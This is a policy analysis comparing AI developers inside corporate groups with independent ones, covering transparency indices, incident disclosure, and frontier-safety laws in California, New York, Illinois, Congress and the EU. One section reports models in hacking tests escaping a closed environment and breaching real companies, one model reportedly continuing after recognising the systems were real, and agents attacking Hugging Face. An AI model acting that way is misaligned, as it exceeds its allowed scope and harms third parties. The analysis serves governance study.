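Releasing a model's weights can also raise or lower a developer's scores. Once anyone can download a model, the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it, which makes some safeguards impossible. But releasing a model also discloses a good deal about it. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without in every part of the index, although Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were still in the bottom half overall.

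Transparency also depends on who the customers are. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon sell mainly to businesses, which tend to ask questions before they buy. On average, they earned about five times as many points as the other developers for describing how they built their models. Two are affiliated and two are independent.

A company's transparency score can also change a lot while its owner stays the same. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stricter indicators explain part of these drops, but IBM's and Writer's scores rose under the same indicators.

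All three teams relied largely on what companies chose to disclose, and a careful company may disclose little. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 signatories, including Meta, zero for protecting model weights because they found no public evidence of it. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies did describe such protections, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. Some of the companies that earlier scored zero may therefore have had protections they hadn't disclosed.

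A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, because the cloud company does not share the figures. Wan and colleagues now award the point for energy use if the developer says it lacks the figures for this reason and names the supplier. Under the earlier rules, an independent developer could lose points because its supplier withheld the figures, while one affiliated with its supplier could in principle ask a colleague for them.

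Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index and received no score. If the most secretive groups tend to decline, the average score for affiliated companies is too high.

### What happened when xAI changed hands

A better test would follow one developer from independence into a group. xAI is the only recent case among the companies in these rankings. It scored 1.17 and placed fourth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published two months before SpaceX announced the acquisition. By July 2026 it had dropped to 0.65 and seventh place.

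The takeover may not explain xAI's fall. DeepSeek, which was not taken over by a large technology group, fell slightly further over the same period, from 1.02 to 0.47. Meta, which has belonged to a large group throughout, rose from 1.10 to 1.32. The institute had also increased the number of indicators from 35 to 37. Musk ran xAI both before and after the sale, so this takeover changed less than most would.

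Ownership also made no visible difference to whether companies kept their most important promises. Two independent developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and two inside large groups, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all pledged in some form to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. The Future of Life Institute reports that all four have since weakened or dropped those pledges.

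### Can a parent or partner override the laboratory?

Averages can't show whether a parent ever overrules its laboratory on safety. Individual cases might, although outsiders rarely learn who decided what.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, a short document on a model's tests and limitations, until April. Stanford HAI describes both the card and the fuller technical report as significantly delayed, and notes that British lawmakers questioned Google about its public commitments to release such documents. The delay is consistent with a group wanting its product out quickly and leaving the safety paperwork for later, but nothing public shows that Google's management pushed the laboratory to do this. xAI, which was still independent, did no better that year, sharing no information about its model's risks or what it did to reduce them.

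A case involving Microsoft and OpenAI shows more about who makes release decisions. Their joint safety board was supposed to approve important releases. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. That version used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft at first disputed the claim and later confirmed it.

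Microsoft, as OpenAI's partner, had the model and could release it to users before the safety board had reviewed it. The same could happen between two divisions of one company, where the laboratory would have less power to object. But OpenAI was not a Microsoft subsidiary, so this case isn't evidence that affiliated laboratories are careless.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence, partly because they believed a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing.

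This confirms that the parent makes the final decision, but it doesn't mean that DeepMind's models became more dangerous, and DeepMind still ranks well above most independent developers. Formal independence has also proved weaker than it looks. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

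### How four developers disclosed the same kind of incident

In 2026 four developers had to respond to much the same problem. A security company called Irregular was testing their models' hacking abilities in what should have been a closed environment, and the models reached the systems of real companies. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports Irregular's statement that all the breaches were part of the same issue and that it told the developers about them in late July. The comparison is unusually fair because the same outside firm informed an affiliated and an independent developer at about the same time.

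According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April. Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, calls Google one of the few AI laboratories that had not yet disclosed a security lapse.

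The table also includes a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident's dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and from Fortune.

| Developer | Kind | Event | Developer learned of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | From April | Late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Independent | Date unclear | Late July | Before 18 September |
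| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Independent | 11–13 July | 20 July | After Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July |
| Meta | Affiliated | Date unclear | Late July | Before 18 September |
| Google | Affiliated | May | Late July | 18 September, after the press asked |

Google informed the three affected companies and the federal authorities, according to RTVI's *Нейросеть от Google случайно взломала три реальные компании во время теста*, a Russian-language account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Google saw no need to tell the public, because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised that it was in a real company's system. It compared this to researchers privately reporting software flaws.

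Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, rejected the comparison. He told the Journal that Google was hiding behind customs meant for a different problem, and that the public has a right to know when AI models escape their limits and break into real systems. He has a point, because private reporting is meant to give a company time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it, and Irregular says it had fixed the known problems on its side weeks before Google spoke.

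Anthropic, an independent developer, disclosed its incident within days, while the developer affiliated with Alphabet took about seven weeks. Alphabet may not be to blame for the difference, because the incidents differed in seriousness. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Claude, unlike Gemini, continued after identifying the companies it had reached as real. Anthropic therefore had a more serious incident to report, and might have looked much worse if a newspaper had found it first.

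The independent developers' openness also had limits. OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face attack quiet, since the victim had announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, only after one of its researchers had resigned over safety concerns. Developers inside large groups also differed from each other, as Meta disclosed its case before Google did.

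Size could still have influenced Google's decision. Investors in Anthropic are investing almost entirely in Claude, so they would want to know that it had broken into three organisations. A similar incident with Gemini would be minor to investors in Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. A large group may therefore face less shareholder pressure to volunteer bad news about its AI laboratory, even if the laboratory's staff are just as careful.

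## Do US laws treat affiliated and independent developers alike?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, but three states have. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. None of these laws sets separate duties for affiliated developers, but all three place their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including the revenue of the rest of their group. A laboratory inside a large group therefore has the heavier duties from the start, while an independent one has them only once its own revenue exceeds $500 million.

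### Two tiers of developer

SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control.

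New York's amended law uses nearly the same words (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), as does Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The table shows who has which duty.

| Duty | Who has it | Differences between the states |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report with each new model: release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | Every frontier developer | None of substance |
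| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens lives | Every frontier developer | None |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | None |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | From January 2028 in Illinois |
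| Add risk assessments and their results to the model report | Large only | Machine-readable in Illinois |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large only | None of substance |
| Give staff an anonymous channel for safety concerns | Large only | Not in New York |
| File a disclosure statement and pay towards the cost of oversight | Large only | Not in California |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large only | Only in Illinois, from January 2028 |

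The first tier requires little of a small developer. Most of what the developer has to publish would fit on one page, and much of it would appear in its advertising anyway. The report is also due only when the developer "deploys" a model by giving it to a third party. A later section discusses whether a sister company counts as a third party.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other critical safety incidents are a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage), and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. The breaches in Irregular's tests would probably not have met this definition, in which case these laws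 would have let Anthropic and Google choose when to disclose them.

### Whose revenue counts, and who has the duties

The drafters of SB 53 added the two tiers late. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that they wanted stricter transparency requirements for "better-resourced" developers and minimum requirements for everyone else. In the same round of amendments, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

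If resources are the reason for the higher tier, counting affiliates makes sense. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue can afford a compliance department if its parent has $300 billion. The words "together with its affiliates" also prevent a group from avoiding the higher tier by keeping sales off its laboratory's books. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) omits these words from its summary, so the test appears to cover only the developer's own sales.

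Under the New York and Illinois laws, two companies controlled by the same individual can also be affiliates, because the definition of "person" includes individuals. So xAI was arguably an affiliate of SpaceX before SpaceX bought it, since Musk controlled both.

Revenue is a worse guide to an independent laboratory's resources. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model above the threshold, it would have only the first-tier duties, while an in-house team at Amazon that trained the same model and sold nothing would have all the duties. This is probably the clearest case in which the state laws treat the two kinds of developer differently, and the difference is hard to defend on grounds of safety or resources.

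The affiliates' revenue also brings the developer into the higher tier without giving the affiliates any duties. New York's act uses the word "affiliate" only in the revenue count. If the laboratory is a separate subsidiary, the subsidiary has to write the framework and report incidents, and the state would fine it for violations. If the laboratory is an in-house team, as at Meta, Meta itself has the duties. A group can therefore choose which of its companies is responsible to the state by how it structures them.

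### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework, model-report and related duties in the same section of the act, and describes any material departures. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority.

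The auditor may see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, but the developer can forbid copying or require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

A developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the financial-interest rule doesn't mention affiliates. Suppose a group's laboratory is a subsidiary that owns no shares in an auditing firm, while its parent owns a fifth of the firm. Whether the subsidiary may hire the firm depends on whether "financial interest" includes an indirect one. The question doesn't arise in this form for an independent developer, or for an in-house team, where the company that owns the shares is itself the developer. The legislature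 could have covered this case by adding "or its affiliates", as it did for revenue.

### One model, three developers and four triggers

The $500 million test is only one way to decide who has the heavier duties. Three others are worth comparing with it.

Before it was amended, New York's RAISE Act applied to a developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The amendment replaced this compute-based definition with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

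ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models.

The illustrative trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

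Now suppose that three invented firms train the same model, with more than 10^26 operations:

- Firm A is a subsidiary with $20 million in revenue. Its group has $300 billion.
- Firm B is independent and has $400 million in revenue.
- Firm C is identical to B, except that a large cloud company owns 27% of it.

Each firm spent $600 million on AI research and development last year. That included $150 million, at market prices, for the computing to train the model. A's group spent another $4 billion on AI research elsewhere.

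| Trigger | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Further facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million revenue, with affiliates | Covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless 27% amounts to control | Who controls the developer; the revenue of every affiliate |
| RAISE's original $100 million in computing costs | Covered | Covered | Covered | How to price computing from the developer's own group or an investor |
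| ARI's 10^26 operations and $100 million in training | Covered | Covered | Covered | The same, and whether affiliates' training counts |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion in research | Covered only if the group's spending counts | Not covered | Not covered, unless the cloud company's spending counts | What counts as research; whose spending to include |

The revenue test puts A and B in different tiers, although they trained the same model at the same cost. B would join A in the higher tier if its sales grew by a little over a quarter. C's position depends on whether a 27% stake amounts to control, a question that needs its own section.

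The two tests based on training costs treat all three firms alike, which is their main attraction for anyone who thinks developers of equally capable models should have equal duties. They also avoid the question of C's ownership, at least while C's own spending is above the threshold.

But they need a price for the computing. Suppose A's sister company runs the data centre and charges A $80 million for what would cost an outsider $150 million. On A's books, the training costs less than $100 million. An investor could give C a similar discount. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, valued the computing at average market prices for cloud services, whatever the developer had paid. ARI's blueprint refers to what a developer "has spent", and a statute based on it would need a similar rule.

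Ball and Ramakrishnan's test treats the firms alike if it counts each company's spending separately, but treats A differently if it counts the whole group's. Their sample wording doesn't mention affiliates. Elsewhere they describe the target of regulation as a company or, in some cases, a closely related group of companies, so they would probably include the group at least when it had split its spending to stay below the threshold. It is less clear whether they would also include it when the $4 billion pays for unrelated AI research.

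The choice between these triggers makes little difference today for the best-known developers, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are far above all four thresholds. It matters for laboratories with a lot of money and few sales, and for new entrants.

### Why regulate the company instead of the model?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept some difficulty in dealing with corporate groups because they think the alternative, a threshold based on training compute, is worse. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by using more compute to answer each question. A training-compute threshold doesn't count that compute because it is used after training.

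Even training compute is hard to measure. Developers use one model to generate training data for another, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate that data, and how to treat a training run that failed halfway and started again. States could decide differently, so the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

A law could instead apply to developers based on whether their models have dangerous abilities. But if finding such an ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this particularly harmful because the public depends on developers to investigate their own models.

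They compare frontier developers to banks. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make the drug riskier, so regulators can approve the drug itself. A bank's safe product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on how the developer monitors it and responds to new attacks.

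Company-based rules can also avoid disputes over what counts as a "new" model. The state laws require a report for each new or "substantially modified" model, and developers modify their models constantly. A developer could instead report at regular intervals on any new dangerous abilities it has found, and also whenever it makes a major change.

The main objection to a spending test, which Ball and Ramakrishnan take seriously, is that it misses dangerous models from firms well behind the frontier. If many small firms could build a model that helps with biological weapons, rules for a few rich companies would be inadequate. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own, but admit they have no very good answer for the other firms.

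In practice, the states have chosen a mixture. They use training compute to identify the developers and revenue to sort them, and many of the resulting duties concern the company itself, including its internal governance and its own use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a mixture might be a sensible intermediate step. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions.

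### What a stock-market listing hides in New York

New York will require large frontier developers to disclose who owns them. Under section 1428 of the RAISE Act, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it at least every two years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If either is publicly traded, the statement must list only those who own 50% or more.

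Anthropic illustrates the difference. Amazon and Google together own 28% of it, and presumably more than 5% each, so Anthropic would have had to name both if it were still private. But it went public before the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it will file its first statement as a listed company, and neither Amazon nor Google holds close to 50%. Its list might be empty, or it might contain the founders' company, which has just over half of the general votes, if New York reads an "interest" as including votes. OpenAI, which is still private, would have to name Microsoft.

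Anthropic described Amazon's and Google's stakes in its prospectus, which anyone at the New York office can read. However, other rules may not always require investors to disclose such stakes. Federal securities rules make investors declare holdings above 5% in a listed company only if the shares carry votes, and Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic do not.

The higher threshold makes some sense for ordinary companies, since a listed company can have many 5% investors with no influence on it. For AI developers, it excludes the investors who matter most. A cloud company with 15% of a developer may also run its data centres and sell its models, and an official investigating a theft of model weights would want to know that.

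The section is also unclear about mixed cases. A listed group might own 60% of a privately held laboratory, and another technology company might own the rest. The laboratory is private, which suggests that the 5% list applies, but its ultimate parent is public, which suggests the 50% list. If the 50% list applies, the other company's 40% stake would go unreported. The new office can probably solve most of these problems without the legislature, because the act lets it decide what information the statement must contain. It could ask every developer to name any owner of 5% or more that also supplies it with computing.

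### Penalties

Within each state, the maximum fines are the same for every large developer. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million before the law was amended. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* lists the same maximums for Illinois as for New York. A developer that fails to file its ownership statement in New York also risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

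These sums are small for any company in the higher tier. A $1 million fine would be at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer that only just qualifies on its own sales. Firm A's group takes in $1 million in less than two minutes. The fines are only slightly more of a threat to the independent laboratories. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in a single quarter, or about $1 million every 13 minutes, and Microsoft is only one of its suppliers.

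A $1 million fine is 5% of Firm A's own revenue. That could matter if A had to fund itself, but its parent already pays for $600 million of research and would presumably cover the fine.

New York's main penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. An independent laboratory with little revenue therefore has fewer duties and less reason to fear breaking them. Shavell's argument about firms with few assets suggests that such a laboratory should instead face stricter rules than a large developer.

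SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence. For the model in the example, the caps would be $15 million and $45 million, whether A, B or C had trained it. This would treat the three firms more equally than a fine based on revenue, and it would hurt more than a fixed $1 million fine. It would still be minor for A's group, so bad publicity may do more than any of these fines to make a large group comply.

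### The federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed both copying the state laws and overriding them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its most disputed feature, a three-year block on state rules. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the block could displace all three state frontier laws.

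On 23 July the two introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by both revenue and spending. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) puts a developer in the "large" tier if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in qualifying expenditures. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such expenditures, and has all the lower tiers' duties as well as its own. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), assesses a large developer "together with its affiliates" over the previous 36 months.

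This would change the result for the three firms. Suppose their research spending qualifies and has been steady for three years. B and C have each spent $1.8 billion, so both would be large under the bill, although the state laws leave them in the lower tier. A and its group have spent $13.8 billion, so A would be very large if the bill also counts affiliates in its top tier. All three would have substantial duties, and A would have more because of its affiliates' research spending.

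The bill handles laboratories with high spending and low revenue better than the state laws do. But because it sets minimums for both spending and revenue, an independent laboratory with no revenue would stay out of the large tier however much it spent. The same laboratory inside a large group would qualify through its parent's sales. Requiring only one of the two minimums would fix this, but it might also bring in companies with large revenues and only modest AI research.

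In July 2025, Anthropic suggested covering developers that have either yearly revenue of around $100 million or yearly research or capital spending of around $1 billion. That would include B and C on revenue alone, and A only if the law counted its group's revenue or spending. Google and OpenAI have since also published blueprints for federal legislation, according to ARI. ARI's own blueprint goes further in substance than the state laws. Under it, the federal government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and examine developers itself. In an emergency, it could order a developer to stop for 72 hours while it sought a longer order from a court.

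The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 2026. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which could have kept the Illinois audits from starting. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November under which more protective state laws would stay in force. She had not yet released the full text.

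The bill expires with the current Congress in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But the president is a Republican, and the firm considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

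Other states may act first. A Utah bill with the same two tiers, 10^26 operations and $500 million, failed in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If states keep copying California's definitions, they will also copy the rule that counts affiliates' revenue, which misses rich laboratories that have no sales.

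### Whose board?

The Trump administration has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no court can enforce. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

A single board runs the Anthropic company that trains the models, so "the board" is easy to identify. At OpenAI, the term could mean the board of OpenAI Group or that of the Foundation. Meta has one board for its AI laboratories, its social networks and the rest of its business.

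The relevant board is harder to identify for Google, because shareholders elect the board of its parent company, Alphabet. For xAI, a committee of "its" board might mean a committee of SpaceX directors, who also oversee rocket and satellite businesses.

A committee at the top of the group could stop a release even if the head of the search or cloud business wanted it. But it might meet only a few times a year and spend most of its time on other matters. A committee inside the laboratory would know more about the models, but the parent could replace its members or ignore them, much as Google ended DeepMind's attempt to gain more independence.

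The parent's board is probably the better choice, with the laboratory's safety staff reporting to it directly. An expert committee that can't delay a product is of limited use. Illinois law has a milder version of the same problem. It requires a large developer to give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of staff safety complaints. If the developer is a wholly owned subsidiary, those directors may all be employees of the parent, and the law doesn't require anyone to send the complaints further up.

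## Does European Union law treat them alike?

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, mostly treats developers inside large groups and independent ones alike. Its strictest duties for AI models depend on how powerful the model is, so they apply to a small independent laboratory on the same terms as to Google. The Act has nothing like the American states' $500 million revenue test. Belonging to a group matters elsewhere in the Act, mainly for the relief offered to small firms and possibly for the size of the fines.

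### The tier for the most powerful models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains.

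Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

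The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. It sets no minimum for revenue or staff. The three invented firms from the previous section, which trained the same model using more than 10^26 operations, would therefore all have the full set of duties in the EU. So would Safe Superintelligence if it released such a model there, even free of charge.

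A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is exceptionally safe for its size, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold in the higher tier. The Commission considers, among other things, how many users the model has in the EU. This addresses the worry about fast distribution without reference to ownership, since ChatGPT's users count in the same way as Gemini's.

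### Who is the provider?

The duties fall on the "provider", a term that Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the current text. A provider develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". Placing on the market means supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of business.

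Suppose a group has a laboratory in one company and a cloud business in another. If the laboratory trains a model and sells it under its own name, the laboratory is the provider. It remains the provider if the cloud company only resells the model, just as Anthropic is the provider of Claude when Amazon sells it. But if the cloud company has the laboratory train a model and then sells it as its own product, the cloud company is the provider.

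The definition doesn't mention groups, so the same rules apply between sister companies as between unrelated ones. It is less helpful when both companies use the same brand, because a model called "Gemini" could carry the name of several Google companies at once. In practice, the provider's documentation has to name a legal entity, so the group has some freedom to choose which of its companies answers to the Commission.

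Large groups may have less freedom than independent developers to use unreleased models internally. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. However, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it in an internal process that is essential to a service for outsiders. Large groups have more services in which to use an unreleased model, and a group that puts one behind its search engine would probably fall under this rule. An independent laboratory that uses its model only to help write code for the next one might not, though according to an explanatory passage in the Act, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

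### Which authority supervises the products?

A model is usually one part of a product. The Act calls the finished product an "AI system" and has separate rules for it, including strict ones for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. National authorities supervise most AI systems.

In July 2026 the EU changed this division of work. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises a system if the system and the model inside it were made by the same provider, or by two providers in the same "undertaking". There are exceptions, such as for the police and the courts. The AI Office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

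The AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that one Google company builds on another Google company's model. A national authority would supervise an identical tool that an unrelated software firm builds on Claude. If Anthropic built the tool, the AI Office would also supervise it. The amendment therefore stops a group from changing its supervisor by putting the model and the product in separate companies, but it doesn't give the group heavier duties.

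### When does a small laboratory stop being small?

The Act gives some relief to small and medium-sized enterprises, or SMEs. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* defines an SME as an enterprise with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in yearly turnover or no more than €43 million in total assets.

Part of a large group could easily meet these limits on its own, so the calculation includes certain other companies:

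- A *partner* enterprise owns at least 25% of the capital or votes but doesn't control the firm. The firm adds a share of the partner's staff, turnover and assets in proportion to the stake.
- A *linked* enterprise controls the firm, for instance through a majority of the votes or the power to appoint most of the board. The firm adds all of its figures.

If a cloud company with 200,000 staff owns 30% of a laboratory with 120 staff, the SME definition adds 30% of the company's staff, or 60,000, to the laboratory's own. The laboratory then counts as having 60,120 staff, which makes it far too large to be an SME. The table shows how sharply the result depends on the size of the stake.

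| Cloud company's stake | Staff the laboratory adds | Total | Within the SME staff limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0 | 120 | Yes |
| 25% | 50,000 | 50,120 | No |
| 30% | 60,000 | 60,120 | No |
| 60%, with votes | 200,000 | 200,120 | No |

The definition uses the larger of an owner's share of the capital and its share of the votes, so non-voting shares count. A cloud company therefore can't keep a laboratory classified as small by giving up its votes, as it might hope to do under a law based on control. But a company that owns 24% of a laboratory can be its only supplier of computing without affecting that classification.

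Some investors can own 25% or more of a firm without becoming partners. They include venture capital companies, universities and institutional investors such as pension funds, as long as they don't control the firm. Wealthy individuals who regularly invest in start-ups also qualify if they put less than €1.25 million into the firm. If a pension fund owned the 30% in the example, the laboratory would still count as having 120 staff. A cloud company might try to use this exception by investing through a venture capital arm. That would go against the purpose of the definition, which is to exclude firms whose group gives them more economic power than a genuine SME, but the list of exceptions doesn't mention this case.

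The definition also has the same weakness as the American revenue test. A firm has to stay under only one of the two financial limits, so a laboratory with 50 staff, no sales and €3 billion in the bank can be an SME if no investor other than a venture capital fund owns a large stake.

The 2026 amendments extended some of the relief to "small mid-caps", companies too large to count as SMEs. The Act uses the definition in a 2025 recommendation, which sets limits of 750 staff and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)* reports a provisional deal in June 2026 to raise the limits to 1,000 staff and €200 million in turnover. That deal concerns other legislation, so it doesn't automatically change the AI Act. The laboratory with 60,120 staff would be too large under either set of limits.

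SMEs that make high-risk systems may use a simplified quality-management system, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. The owner's size does not matter here, so a laboratory of 120 people loses this option if a company with ten employees owns 30% of it.

None of this makes much difference to a frontier developer. Most of the relief, such as shorter documentation forms, is for makers of high-risk systems. For models, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice lets smaller firms comply in simpler ways, but they must still test systemic-risk models and reduce the risks. A laboratory that gains a great deal of computing power by selling 30% of itself to a cloud company would lose a little administrative help.

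### Does the fine depend on the group's turnover?

Belonging to a group could matter far more when a provider breaks the rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of "their annual total worldwide turnover" in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the provider is a subsidiary, this could mean the subsidiary's turnover alone or that of the whole group.

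Suppose the figures for Firm A in the previous section are in euros, so that the firm has a turnover of €20 million and its group €300 billion. If the fine is based on the firm's own turnover, three per cent is €600,000, so the maximum would be €15 million. If it is based on the group's turnover, the maximum would be €9 billion, 600 times as much. For the independent Firm B, with a turnover of €400 million, the maximum is €15 million on either reading.

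EU competition law has long used the group's turnover in such cases, through the idea of an "undertaking". *Akzo Nobel* (2009) concerned a fine that the Commission had imposed on a chemical group's parent company for its subsidiaries' part in a cartel that sold a vitamin for animal feed. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that an undertaking is an economic unit that can consist of several companies. A parent is responsible for a subsidiary that essentially follows its instructions. If the parent owns all of the subsidiary, the court presumes that it gives such instructions unless it shows otherwise.

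The Court of Justice applied the idea to data protection law in *ILVA* (2025). ILVA, a Danish furniture retailer that belonged to a larger group, had kept data on at least 350,000 former customers for too long. Prosecutors sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner based on the group's turnover, but the first court considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000. The Court of Justice ruled that the turnover of the whole undertaking determines the maximum fine. The actual fine must still be proportionate to the breach, although the court setting it should also consider what the undertaking can afford.

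This helps the case for counting the group, but the data protection law uses the word "undertaking" for its fines and refers to competition law to explain it. Article 101 of the AI Act does neither. Article 99, which covers fines concerning AI systems, does use the word, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows. A provider's lawyers could therefore argue that the legislature deliberately left it out of Article 101.

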